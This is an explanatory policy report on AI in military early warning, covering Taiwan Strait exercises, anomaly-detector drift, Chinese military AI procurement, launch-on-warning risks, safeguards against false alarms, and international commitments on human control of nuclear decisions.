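Faster software would have made little difference to how the 2025 fighting began, because India took fifteen days to choose its response to the Pahalgam attack. Seconds began to matter after the first strikes, when each side was guessing at the other's limits. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) warns that Pakistan's military has promised to retaliate in kind if India attacks again, and urges the two governments to set up a high-level back channel. The military hotline carried the call that ended the fighting on 10 May, but India says Pakistan's director of military operations asked for the ceasefire, while Pakistan says India had asked first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*.

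## How does AI change warning across the Taiwan Strait?

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The strait between them is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and Chinese military aircraft and ships appear around the island almost every day. Taiwan can usually detect them, but it is harder to tell whether a large force has come to rehearse an attack or to start one, because the first hours of either could look much the same. Phua opens the RSIS commentary with one such exercise and argues that warning can arrive before understanding.

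### Less and less notice

China published the closure areas for its August 2022 drills more than a day before they began. *Establishment of Exercise Zones of the Joint Sword-2024A* (Huang, 2024) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who cited those warnings as proof that China was acting lawfully. By 2024, China had stopped giving such notice. It announced Joint Sword-2024A on the morning of 23 May and began it at once. At 8:50 a.m., Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024) said it was sending out sea, air and ground forces in response.

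Over the 24 hours to 6 a.m. the next day, the ministry counted 49 Chinese aircraft, 19 navy ships and seven coast guard ships, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Thirty-five of the aircraft crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait, and some came within 74 kilometres of the northern port of Keelung. A fighter flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in about five minutes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Sword 2024A Blockades and Gray Zone Tactics* notes that China gave no coordinates for the exercise, so the two sides' maps differed slightly. Taiwanese officers therefore could not check whether Chinese ships were staying inside a declared area.

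The Justice Mission 2025 exercise began on 29 December 2025, less than an hour after China announced it, according to The Aviationist (2025). Mahadzir (2025) reports that China's aviation authority issued a notice to pilots at 7:30 that morning. The live firing was due the next day, so there was about a day's warning of the most dangerous part. In the first 24 hours Taiwan counted 130 aircraft, 90 of which crossed the median line, along with 14 warships and eight government vessels, according to official figures carried by Focus Taiwan (2025). Chinese ships east of the island also declared an extra exercise zone by radio that morning and lifted it around noon.

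On the second day, rocket artillery in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, fired into the northern zones. The rockets landed around the line 24 nautical miles (44 kilometres) off Taiwan's coast, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. Radar can track a rocket's path and show that it will fall in the sea, but before the launch, nothing about the launchers would have shown whether the crews meant to hit the water or the land behind it.

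The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* compiles the ministry's totals for the named exercises since 2023 (the PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is China's military). These totals may count a ship more than once if it stayed for several days.

| Exercise | Days | Aircraft sorties | Sorties per day | Naval vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | 3 | 232 | 77 | 32 |
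| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | 2 | 111 | 56 | 46 |
| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | 1 | 153 | 153 | 14 |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | 2 | 135 | 68 | 38 |
| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | 3 | 210 | 70 | 48 |

China neither named nor announced its latest large exercise. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that in early November 2026 China massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels across the western Pacific and practised attacks on cities, including Taiwan's. The official said the deployment was larger than Justice Mission (AsiaOne, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026). China described its aircraft carrier's part as routine. The official was anonymous and Taiwan has an interest in publicising such pressure, but Taiwan's defence minister also spoke openly of Chinese drills to keep other forces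 out of the area.

All of these exercises ended without an attack, but exercises have served as cover for an invasion before. In early 2022, Russia said the troops it had gathered near Ukraine were training, and then it invaded.

### When a build-up becomes normal

An anomaly detector, which flags departures from the usual pattern, seems well suited to warning across the strait, but somebody has to decide what counts as usual, and that has changed fast. The U.S. Department of War's most recent annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), gives Taiwan's count of Chinese flights into its air defence identification zone, an area beyond its airspace where it monitors approaching aircraft. The count rose from 1,641 in 2023 to 3,067 in 2024.

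Suppose engineers had trained a program on data from 2023, when the monthly average was 137 flights, and set it to raise an alert at 50 per cent above that, or 205. In 2024 the monthly average was 256, so the program would have raised an alert in most months and officers would have learned to ignore it. If the program instead kept updating its average from the latest 12 months, by the end of 2024 it would raise an alert only above 383 flights. A month with 300 flights, more than twice the 2023 average, would not trigger an alert.

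China could exploit the second design by increasing its activity slowly. Suppose a program raises an alert when daily flights exceed the average of the past 12 months by more than half. If China usually flies ten a day, the threshold is 15. If it then flies 5 per cent more each month, its flights never exceed the moving average by more than about 35 per cent, so the program raises no alert. After two years, China would be flying 32 a day and the threshold would be about 36, so a first wave of 35 aircraft would not trigger an alert.

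Real flight numbers are much more uneven than this and do not rise every year. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, reports that Taiwan detected 294 Chinese sorties in November 2026, the most in any month of that year and 30 per cent above the average of the previous ten months. But there were 402 in November 2025 and 420 in November 2024. A detector would therefore have found November 2026 unusually busy compared with recent months, but unusually quiet compared with the same month in earlier years. There is a good argument for comparing it with earlier Novembers, because autumn is the traditional peak season for Chinese drills (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears*, 2026).

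The daily figures don't show what China intends either. On 2 November Taiwan counted 49 Chinese aircraft, the year's highest number, although its defence ministry announced none of the joint Chinese air and sea patrols that account for most peaks. On 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections, it counted none. A lull could reflect restraint, bad weather, or an air force resting its crews and repairing its aircraft before a war.

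Engineers can reduce the drift by running a fixed baseline beside the moving one and showing officers both. By comparing the two, officers could see how far "normal" had moved, but not why.

### What a drill would not need

Counting aircraft is a poor way to tell a drill from a war, since both need aircraft. Other preparations are better evidence. In January 2022, for example, American officials told Reuters that Russia had sent blood supplies to its forces near Ukraine, which they took as a sign that the troops might fight.

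The amount of such evidence would depend on the kind of attack. The U.S. Department of War describes four Chinese options: coercion short of war, missile and air strikes, a blockade, and a landing. It judges that China almost certainly lacks the military ships and aircraft to carry a large invasion force, and notes that the Chinese navy trains with civilian ferries. Dozens of ferries leaving their routes and gathering near army ports would be hard to hide. AI would be good at noticing this, because ferries have timetables and most broadcast their positions.

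Missile strikes would need much less preparation, and the Pentagon believes that China's forces opposite Taiwan could act "with minimal warning". A blockade might start as an exercise that did not end. The Global Taiwan Institute's *The PLA’s Inauguration Gift to President Lai* (2024) did not present Joint Sword-2024A as a sign of imminent attack, but predicted more blockade drills. In the days before Justice Mission, Chinese coast guard ships practised boarding and seizing vessels in shipping lanes off eastern Taiwan, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025). Software might have flagged this as a precursor. But each time China rehearses such a step without going further, the step becomes weaker evidence of war.

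### Taiwan's radar and America's picture

Taiwan's main warning of ballistic missiles comes from a large American-built radar on Leshan, a mountain in Hsinchu County, which entered service in 2013. An air force general said at the time that it would give more than six minutes' warning of a surprise attack. By the lowest-energy formula used for the Korean flight times, a missile must start at least about 635 kilometres away to stay in the air that long. One launched from the Fujian coast, 200 kilometres from its target, would land after about three minutes and 20 seconds. The radar cannot move, and the Pentagon lists radar sites among the likely first targets of a Chinese missile campaign.

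Taiwan's forces share their tracks over a network called Po Sheng, which uses an American-designed data link. In October 2025 President Lai announced plans for T-Dome, an air defence system that would connect sensors to weapons more closely. His government then proposed a special defence budget that included AI-assisted command systems. These plans and spending requests do not show that AI sorts warnings in Taiwan's command centres today.

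Local commanders far from those centres could end up making the decision. In December 2025 the defence ministry told lawmakers that if China attacked suddenly, units would fight under decentralised command without waiting for orders. This would keep Taiwan's forces fighting after a strike on their headquarters, but local commanders would have to judge whether an exercise had turned into an attack, possibly with only software to help them.

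Any decision by the United States to help would rest largely on its own sensors. Its infrared satellites would detect missile launches, and its Pacific commanders can use Maven, the data-fusion software used in the war with Iran. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a set of AI tools for military planning, with Indo-Pacific Command among the first users. How much of this information would reach Taipei is secret. If Taipei, Tokyo and Washington all relied on the same American feed, they could agree on a warning without having confirmed it independently.

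### A satellite called a missile

On 9 January 2024, four days before Taiwan's presidential election, phones across the island sounded an alert about a Chinese rocket. The Chinese text correctly said that China had launched a satellite, which had flown over the south. The English text read, "Missile flyover Taiwan airspace, be aware." The rocket carried an X-ray telescope and crossed Taiwan far above the atmosphere.

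The defence ministry apologised and said staff had not updated the English wording of a standard message. The foreign minister, Joseph Wu, was speaking to foreign reporters when the phones went off, and he told them it was a satellite launch. Opposition politicians accused the government of frightening voters. The president's office said it had ruled out a Chinese attempt to influence the election.

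The radar and the classification were correct, but at the last step the assessment went out in a template written for something else. A translation program working from the Chinese text would probably have produced the right word. Instead, foreign embassies, traders and any software monitoring English-language news received an official statement from Taiwan's government that a missile was overhead. If it had come during a Chinese exercise, a reader abroad would have had little reason to doubt it.

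### China's AI: requests, contracts and use

Chinese doctrine gives AI a large role in command. According to the Pentagon, the PLA's core operational concept, multi-domain precision warfare, would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an enemy's forces and speed up decisions. The concept describes how Chinese officers want to fight, but it doesn't show what their software can do.

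*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related purchasing requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some asked for software to predict world events from news, social media and business data. Others asked for programs to correlate intelligence from several sources, or to learn the routine patterns of ships at sea, the first step in spotting unusual patterns. Many of the projects were small and due within three to six months, so they were probably experiments.

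| Evidence | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Multi-domain precision warfare | What commanders want |
| Requests | More than 9,000 notices, 2023–24 | What units tried to buy |
| Contract awards | 2,857 notices, 2023–24 | That a supplier won the work |
| Reported use | Simulated battlefields and models of the enemy | That some personnel use AI, mainly for training and planning |

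Probasco and colleagues stress that the requests do not show whether anyone delivered a working system. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analyses 2,857 awards, which are somewhat better evidence of delivery. The last row is based on The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. None of this proves that AI already classifies missile warnings for Chinese commanders.

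If China does come to rely on software that analyzes the news, foreign governments will have to consider how that software would interpret their signals. A carrier's departure, meant as reassurance, might resemble the start of earlier operations in the training data. The PLA has also asked for a system to produce deepfakes from a library of material in at least ten languages. Those deepfakes could end up in the public sources that the PLA's prediction software uses.

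### Chinese doubts about AI in command

Chinese military experts have published many of the same worries as Western ones. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* found that many of them distrusted AI that had not proved reliable, and feared that it could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. They also complained about poor military data, weak sensors and inadequate testing. The review covered more than 50 Chinese articles, and some of their authors feared escalation as far as nuclear war, according to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*

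Lawfare reports that most of these authors belong to the PLA or to China's defence industry, so they have a stake in the technology, but they do not decide policy. An older CSET study found that Chinese experts worried American AI would leave China less time to respond to an attack, and noted that they tended to overestimate what American systems could do. That fear could lead China to act hastily even if the American software did not work.

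Distrust of their officers gives some of China's leaders a reason to want AI despite these doubts. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that continuing corruption at the top could push leaders towards AI as a safeguard against disloyalty. But AI would depend on data from the same organisation. In March 2024 He Weidong, who was then one of China's two most senior generals and was reportedly detained a year later, criticised officers for sending false reports to the military leadership. A program trained on such reports would learn from them as if they were true.

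### Launch on warning and no first use

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China now has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Many in Washington see this growth as a race to match the American arsenal, while *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) argues from Chinese sources that the size of the force has always depended on whom China's leaders saw as the main enemy.

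In a crisis over Taiwan, the change in how China might launch its nuclear missiles matters more than the number of warheads it has. The U.S. Department of War says China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", its version of launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the track, so China can check a warning with two kinds of sensor. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, and in December 2024 it fired several missiles in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require.

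A missile from the American mainland takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which would leave about 26 minutes after the alert. One from a submarine 3,000 kilometres away takes about 13 minutes, which would leave nine or ten for radars to confirm the attack, leaders to decide and crews to launch. AI could save little time, because at most two and a half minutes pass between detection and alert, and part of that is presumably used for checking.

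Launching on warning is compatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first only if the warning is right. If the warning is false, a government that believes it is retaliating has used nuclear weapons first. China could avoid that risk by waiting for an explosion before it launches. Its mobile missiles and submarines give it some ability to wait, but its silos might not survive. Loading missiles into silos also does not mean that they carry warheads in peacetime, or that leaders have decided to launch on warning in every crisis.

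### Conventional strikes that could look nuclear

In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would have ordinary military reasons to attack systems that China also needs for nuclear war. China's early-warning radars can track satellites as well as missiles, so the United States might hit them to protect its own satellites. The DF-26 missile can reach American bases on Guam with a conventional or nuclear warhead, and the Pentagon considers it well suited to a small nuclear weapon. If the United States struck DF-26 launchers to protect Guam, Beijing could see the strike as the start of an effort to destroy its nuclear force.

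Losing a radar would also remove a check on the next false alarm. In the earlier illustrative example, a satellite alarm during a crisis had about a 50 per cent chance of being real. A working radar that then found nothing would lower that chance to about 1 per cent, provided the two sensors' errors were unrelated, but if the radar had been destroyed, the chance would stay at about 50 per cent.

Software trained on peacetime data could make this worse. A major radar seldom goes silent in peacetime without a known reason, so silence would be alarming. During a conventional war, an American missile might have hit the radar, so its silence would be much weaker evidence of a coming nuclear attack, and a program that did not take the war into account would overrate the danger.

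China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first should make leaders in Beijing more willing to wait, and it gives American officers a reason not to assume that a DF-26 in flight is nuclear. But the Pentagon argues that China also wants its nuclear weapons to deter conventional intervention, which makes their role in a Taiwan war harder to interpret and raises the risk of unintended escalation. Chinese officials repeat the promise when asked about this, but it has never been tested by a conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles.

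### Who can call whom?

China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The channels began to reopen after the two presidents met in November 2023. In 2024 the defence ministers spoke by video in April and met in May, and officers resumed regular talks on safety at sea. In September the American commander in the Pacific held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. The Pentagon's list of contacts for that year includes no such call with the Eastern Theatre Command, which would command Chinese forces in a war over Taiwan.

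Late in 2024 China refused a meeting with the American defence secretary and ignored a request from America's top general for a call. The Pentagon concludes that China grants and withdraws such contacts to reward or punish American behaviour, so contact is most likely to fail when tension is highest. China also suspended arms control talks in 2024, though the two governments agreed that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

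Relations have since improved. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up channels to defuse problems, and the next month the Pentagon promised wider military contacts in a report. A duty officer would need such a channel to deal with an error like the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship in 2026. China notified Washington before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but the two countries have no regular arrangement for this like the one China has with Russia.

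Taipei and Beijing have no working official line. In 2015 they set up a hotline between the heads of the offices that handle their relations, but it never linked the two militaries. Beijing cut off official contact in 2016, after a president from the Democratic Progressive Party took office in Taipei. Messages can pass through Washington or private intermediaries, but this takes time and leaves each side unsure who is speaking for whom. Ships can still talk to each other over open marine radio, which China used to announce its extra exercise zone in December 2025. Radio contact may prevent a collision, but a captain may still not know whether the exercise is meant to end.

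## Which safeguards would stop a false alarm from leading to an attack?

Engineers, officers and diplomats can each stop a false alarm from leading to an attack, at different points. No safeguard works against every kind of error, and each requires a force that may one day face a real attack to give up time, money or secrecy.

### Before the alert reaches an officer

Independent sensors protect against faulty equipment and misclassification, and they have the best record of any safeguard. In 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars that had detected nothing showed that NORAD's alarms were false. To keep AI from weakening this protection, engineers can train the satellite and radar classifiers on different data, run them on separate computers, and show officers both results before any program merges them. Agahi describes software that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier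 missiles. This might help rule out sunlight as the cause, but it uses data from the same satellite, so it doesn't replace a second sensor.

Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack may take up much of an incoming weapon's three-minute flight. A government can limit the effect of this delay by requiring two sensors for a counter-strike but only one for sirens, because a needless siren does little harm.

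Access to raw data lets an officer find out why the machine raised an alert. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Defense Science Board found that when the Patriot system's assumptions failed in 2003, its operators had no way to question the sensor data. Higgins wants decision-makers always to be able to check AI against independent sources, and warning systems to keep working if the AI fails. That requires people who can read the data without AI. A headquarters that has replaced most of its analysts with AI can't simply switch it off, so it would have to keep more staff and train them on some shifts without AI. Raw data alone is still a weak safeguard, as the USS Vincennes case showed.

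### Labels on AI-generated intelligence

In the 2026 ship case, a chatbot's mistake circulated as an ordinary intelligence report. A label on the report could have shown every reader at the start how the analyst had produced it.

A useful label would mark which claims in a report came from an AI model, give the model's name and version, link to the original intercepts, and name the person who checked the claims. The links would show when two reports rely on the same intercept and so count as one source. Labelling the whole report "AI-assisted" would not be enough, because it would not show whether AI made an assessment or only formatted the text. If officers use AI to tidy most of their prose, nearly every report will have that label and readers will stop noticing it. Software that condenses reports would have to keep the more detailed label in its summaries.

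Labelling AI-written assessments would take analysts a few minutes per report, and some readers might reject a correct assessment because a machine wrote it. There is little evidence that labels work. West Point cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers, so the word "AI" may make little difference unless the label also shows readers what to check.

### Tests on rare and deceptive cases

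Testing can reveal errors that peacetime use would not. Few data exist on nuclear crises, as Messmer notes, so testers have to invent scenarios that include unusual attacks, harmless events that resemble attacks, and deliberate attempts to deceive the system.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon cannot test the software independently at the necessary scale. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced general-purpose models within 30 days of their release. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but neither was in place by its deadline. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent centres that would compare the software with human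 analysts, try to deceive it, measure how carefully operators check it at wartime speed, and repeat the tests for every new version.

Computers can replay recorded data in hours, but tests with crews are slower. At ten simulated attacks a day, the 300 needed to confirm a 99 per cent hit rate would fill the whole 30 days. Until the tests ended, crews would keep using older software that might be worse. Tests also cover only the situations the testers think of.

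### Responses that an officer can take back

Better equipment doesn't help when all the sensors are right but someone misreads the purpose of what they detected. The safest course is then a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. Phua proposes, in the RSIS commentary on warning and understanding, that crisis procedures distinguish between internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible movements, public signals and commitments to allies. Planners can grade these measures using Phua's four questions. The answers below are illustrative.

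| Response | Visible to others? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows later options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check other sensors, wake leaders | No | Yes | No | No |
| Send crews to launchers inside the base | Partly | Within minutes | No | Slightly |
| Move launchers out of the base | Yes | Within hours | No | Yes, if the rival does the same |
| Promise to support an ally | Perhaps | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
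| Threaten retaliation in public | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Strike | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A response that is harder to undo should require stronger evidence. On average, a response does more good than harm when

*chance of attack > harm if the alarm is false ÷ (harm if the alarm is false + harm avoided if it is real)*

Suppose that waking leaders does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false and prevents 2,000 units if it is real. Waking them is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.05 per cent. If moving launchers does 50 units of harm in a false alarm and prevents 500 in a real attack, the chance must be above about 9 per cent. If a strike does 10,000 units of harm in a false alarm and prevents 1,000 in a real attack, the chance must be above about 91 per cent.

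In the earlier illustrative example, a satellite alarm in peacetime had a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, enough to justify waking leaders but nothing more. In a crisis the chance was 50 per cent, enough to justify moving launchers but not striking. Confirmation by radar raised that chance to 99 per cent if the two sensors' errors were unrelated, but only to 66 per cent if the radar repeated half of the satellite's false alarms. So whether the evidence reached the threshold for a strike would depend on how independent the radar's errors were of the satellite's.

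Graded responses reduce readiness, because a force still in its bases loses more if the attack is real. Precautions that a rival cannot see also do nothing to deter it. Moving launchers out of their bases may frighten a rival that has no plan to attack, but it may also lead one that was planning an attack to abandon it. The best evidence for graded responses comes from the NORAD alarms, when crews who had started their engines could switch them off again, but there are only a handful of these cases. Commanders can also misjudge what the other side can see.

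### Someone to argue that the alarm is false

In a crisis, officers who expect an attack may not look for a harmless explanation. A commander can assign one person on each shift to look for one and present it before anyone recommends an irreversible step. That officer would ask whether the other side had announced a test, whether the sensors shared a computer, and what an accident would look like. Sankaran's proposed algorithm would do something similar, but a person can also use information that the software lacks.

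Assigning an officer to challenge assessments has a precedent in Israel, where military intelligence created a unit to challenge its own after it failed to foresee the attack of October 1973. That unit was a response to a missed attack, so it is only indirect evidence about false alarms. In a 2001 laboratory study, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people told to disagree. Colleagues may also stop listening to an officer who argues the same case on every shift, so rotating the job might help.

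In the earlier example, a 30-second argument would take up less than a fifth of the 160 seconds leaders had with AI, but half of the 60 seconds they had without it. If missiles arrive too quickly for that, the officer can still argue against a counter-strike after the first impact.

### Advance notice and working telephones

Advance notice of launches and exercises helps other governments avoid misreading their purpose, though it reveals test schedules. An attacker can announce an exercise as cover, so a notice should lower suspicion without removing it. Notice also has to reach the radar crews, which it didn't before the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch. Governments could send it straight to each other's warning centres as well as to their foreign ministries. Exemptions can weaken the system too. Europe's Vienna Document agreement requires at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or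 more troops, but exempts snap drills that the troops don't know about in advance.

Hotlines can help once a missile is in the air, if someone answers within a minute or two. On each of the three frontiers, official lines have been cut, left unanswered or not used when they were needed. The side that made the mistake is best placed to call because it is the first to know what happened. In 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency lost time correcting a false missile alert because it had no message prepared. A missile unit could have a message ready for an accidental launch, and the duty officer could have standing permission to send it. An attacker could misuse such a message to delay the response to a first missile, but a second missile would show that the message was false.

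Higgins also urges nuclear powers to strengthen crisis channels that deal with AI, and to continue unofficial talks such as the Normandy P5 Initiative. The initiative brings together experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so it excludes India, Pakistan and both Koreas.

### What governments have promised about AI

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and it provides for no inspections. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning that leads to it. France and Britain have a broader policy of human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions",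 which resembles US Strategic Command's commitment.

American law is narrower. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. In the text published by AGORA, a database of AI laws, these include the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section states a policy but does not ban any particular use. It allows AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section. A Senate bill would go further and prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

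On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but is not legally binding. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Voting against the resolution did not necessarily mean rejecting human control. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems, and Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan, which abstained, argued that the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear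 states manage their systems and what they disclose.

A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed the same day by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

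Support has also weakened at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's document in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish foreign ministry now lists 45 signatories to REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including South Korea and Pakistan but not the United States, China, India or Russia. The summit left out an expert commission's recommendation for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions.

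| Commitment | Does it cover early warning? | Legal force | Nuclear-armed states behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | No | Political statement | United States, China |
| Section 1638, 2024 | No human-control requirement | Statement of policy in US law | United States |
| French-British policy | Yes, through "informing" | National policy | France, Britain |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | By implication | Not binding | None |
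| A Coruña document, 2026 | No nuclear commitment | Not binding | Britain, France, Pakistan |
| Ban-treaty declaration, 2026 | Yes, by name | Political appeal | None |

The last row comes from a conference of the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and named early warning among the systems in which AI could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. In November, separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a commitment to develop rules by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which does not settle whether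 the rules will be binding.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Biden and Xi's promise to keep a human in control of the decision forbids a machine to launch by itself, but it guarantees neither time to think nor independent evidence. A president with 40 seconds, one merged display and one recommended response could approve a strike because of a false alarm without breaking that promise. Messmer notes that people were in the loop when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Human control can also weaken before a crisis, since a president who chooses from a list that software prepared months earlier controls only part of the outcome. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in remarks published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that speed may endanger oversight of the plans behind key decisions.

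The promise is still a minimum safeguard, because it rules out a system in which a sensor triggers a launch directly and keeps a person in place who can refuse. Leaders also give up little by making it, since they rarely want to hand over control of nuclear weapons. Messmer suggests extending the US-Chinese commitment to all nuclear-armed states, or having each declare it separately if they cannot agree on a joint text.

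Governments could also go beyond this minimum by promising not to launch on a warning unless two different kinds of sensor agree and officers have seen each result separately. This rule would address part of the American, British and French objection, because it would allow AI to help identify false alarms. It would also give "human control" a meaning that a military can test. Mennesson and Harjani point out that governments have yet to settle how to define human control or what counts as oversight.

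A minimum decision time is harder to guarantee. If a rule requires that leaders have five minutes to decide but the missile will land in three, the rule effectively bans launching before impact.

### Can a government afford to wait?

Deliberate delay may encourage a surprise attack. If a rival knows that leaders will wait ten minutes, it can try to destroy their launchers and communications in that time.

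The danger of waiting to confirm an attack depends on how many missiles would survive it. Suppose a state has 40 missiles and needs ten survivors to deter its rival. If its missiles sit at a few known bases and a first strike would destroy 90 per cent of them, only four would survive, so the state has a strong reason to launch early. If it disperses and protects them so that a strike destroys half, 20 survive and it can wait to find out whether the attack is real. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India have a practice of storing warheads apart from launchers. These policies show that nuclear powers have accepted some delay in peacetime, though no nuclear attack has tested that choice.

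Dispersing weapons costs money, puts them in the hands of more people and creates more places to guard. It is least provocative when it is routine. AI that finds mobile launchers could force a state to build more of them to feel equally safe.

Having missiles that survive an attack does not protect a city from it. South Korea might be able to retaliate after a strike, but many people in Seoul could already be dead, and its Kill Chain plan exists to prevent those deaths. Waiting is therefore easier to justify for a retaliatory strike than for an interceptor, which is useless after the missile lands.

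### Could a rival verify a limit on software?

Software is harder to check than missiles and launchers, which American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors and satellites could count for decades. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, but software would be hard to check even under a treaty. A government could show inspectors one program and run another, or change the program overnight. Showing them the real program could also teach a rival how to deceive it. If the program used machine learning, even complete access might not reveal how it would react to an unfamiliar attack.

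A digital fingerprint allows a partial check. It is a short code calculated from a program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. A state could deposit the fingerprint with a neutral body and later prove that a program it presents is the same one. This would keep the program's contents secret, but it would not prove that the command centre was running that program.

Physical limits are easier to verify. Inspectors could confirm that a launcher needs two people to turn separate keys and that no cable lets a computer do it for them, although they might miss a hidden connection. They could also check that warheads are stored apart from missiles. If mounting the warheads takes hours, a false alarm cannot cause a launch within minutes, whatever the software recommends. But a state that fears a surprise attack may refuse to store its warheads separately, and few states would welcome foreign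 inspectors at their launchers.

Without inspection, governments have to rely on what others choose to disclose. Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear states to publish their policies and voluntarily inform other governments how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security". The A Coruña document has a similar exception for sharing information on national oversight. Higgins suggests that governments publish their definitions of AI terms and their doctrines on AI and nuclear weapons. That would help rivals understand a government's promises, even if they couldn't check whether it kept them.

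A military also has to know what its own software does before it can convince anyone else. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon relies on companies to assess their own products.
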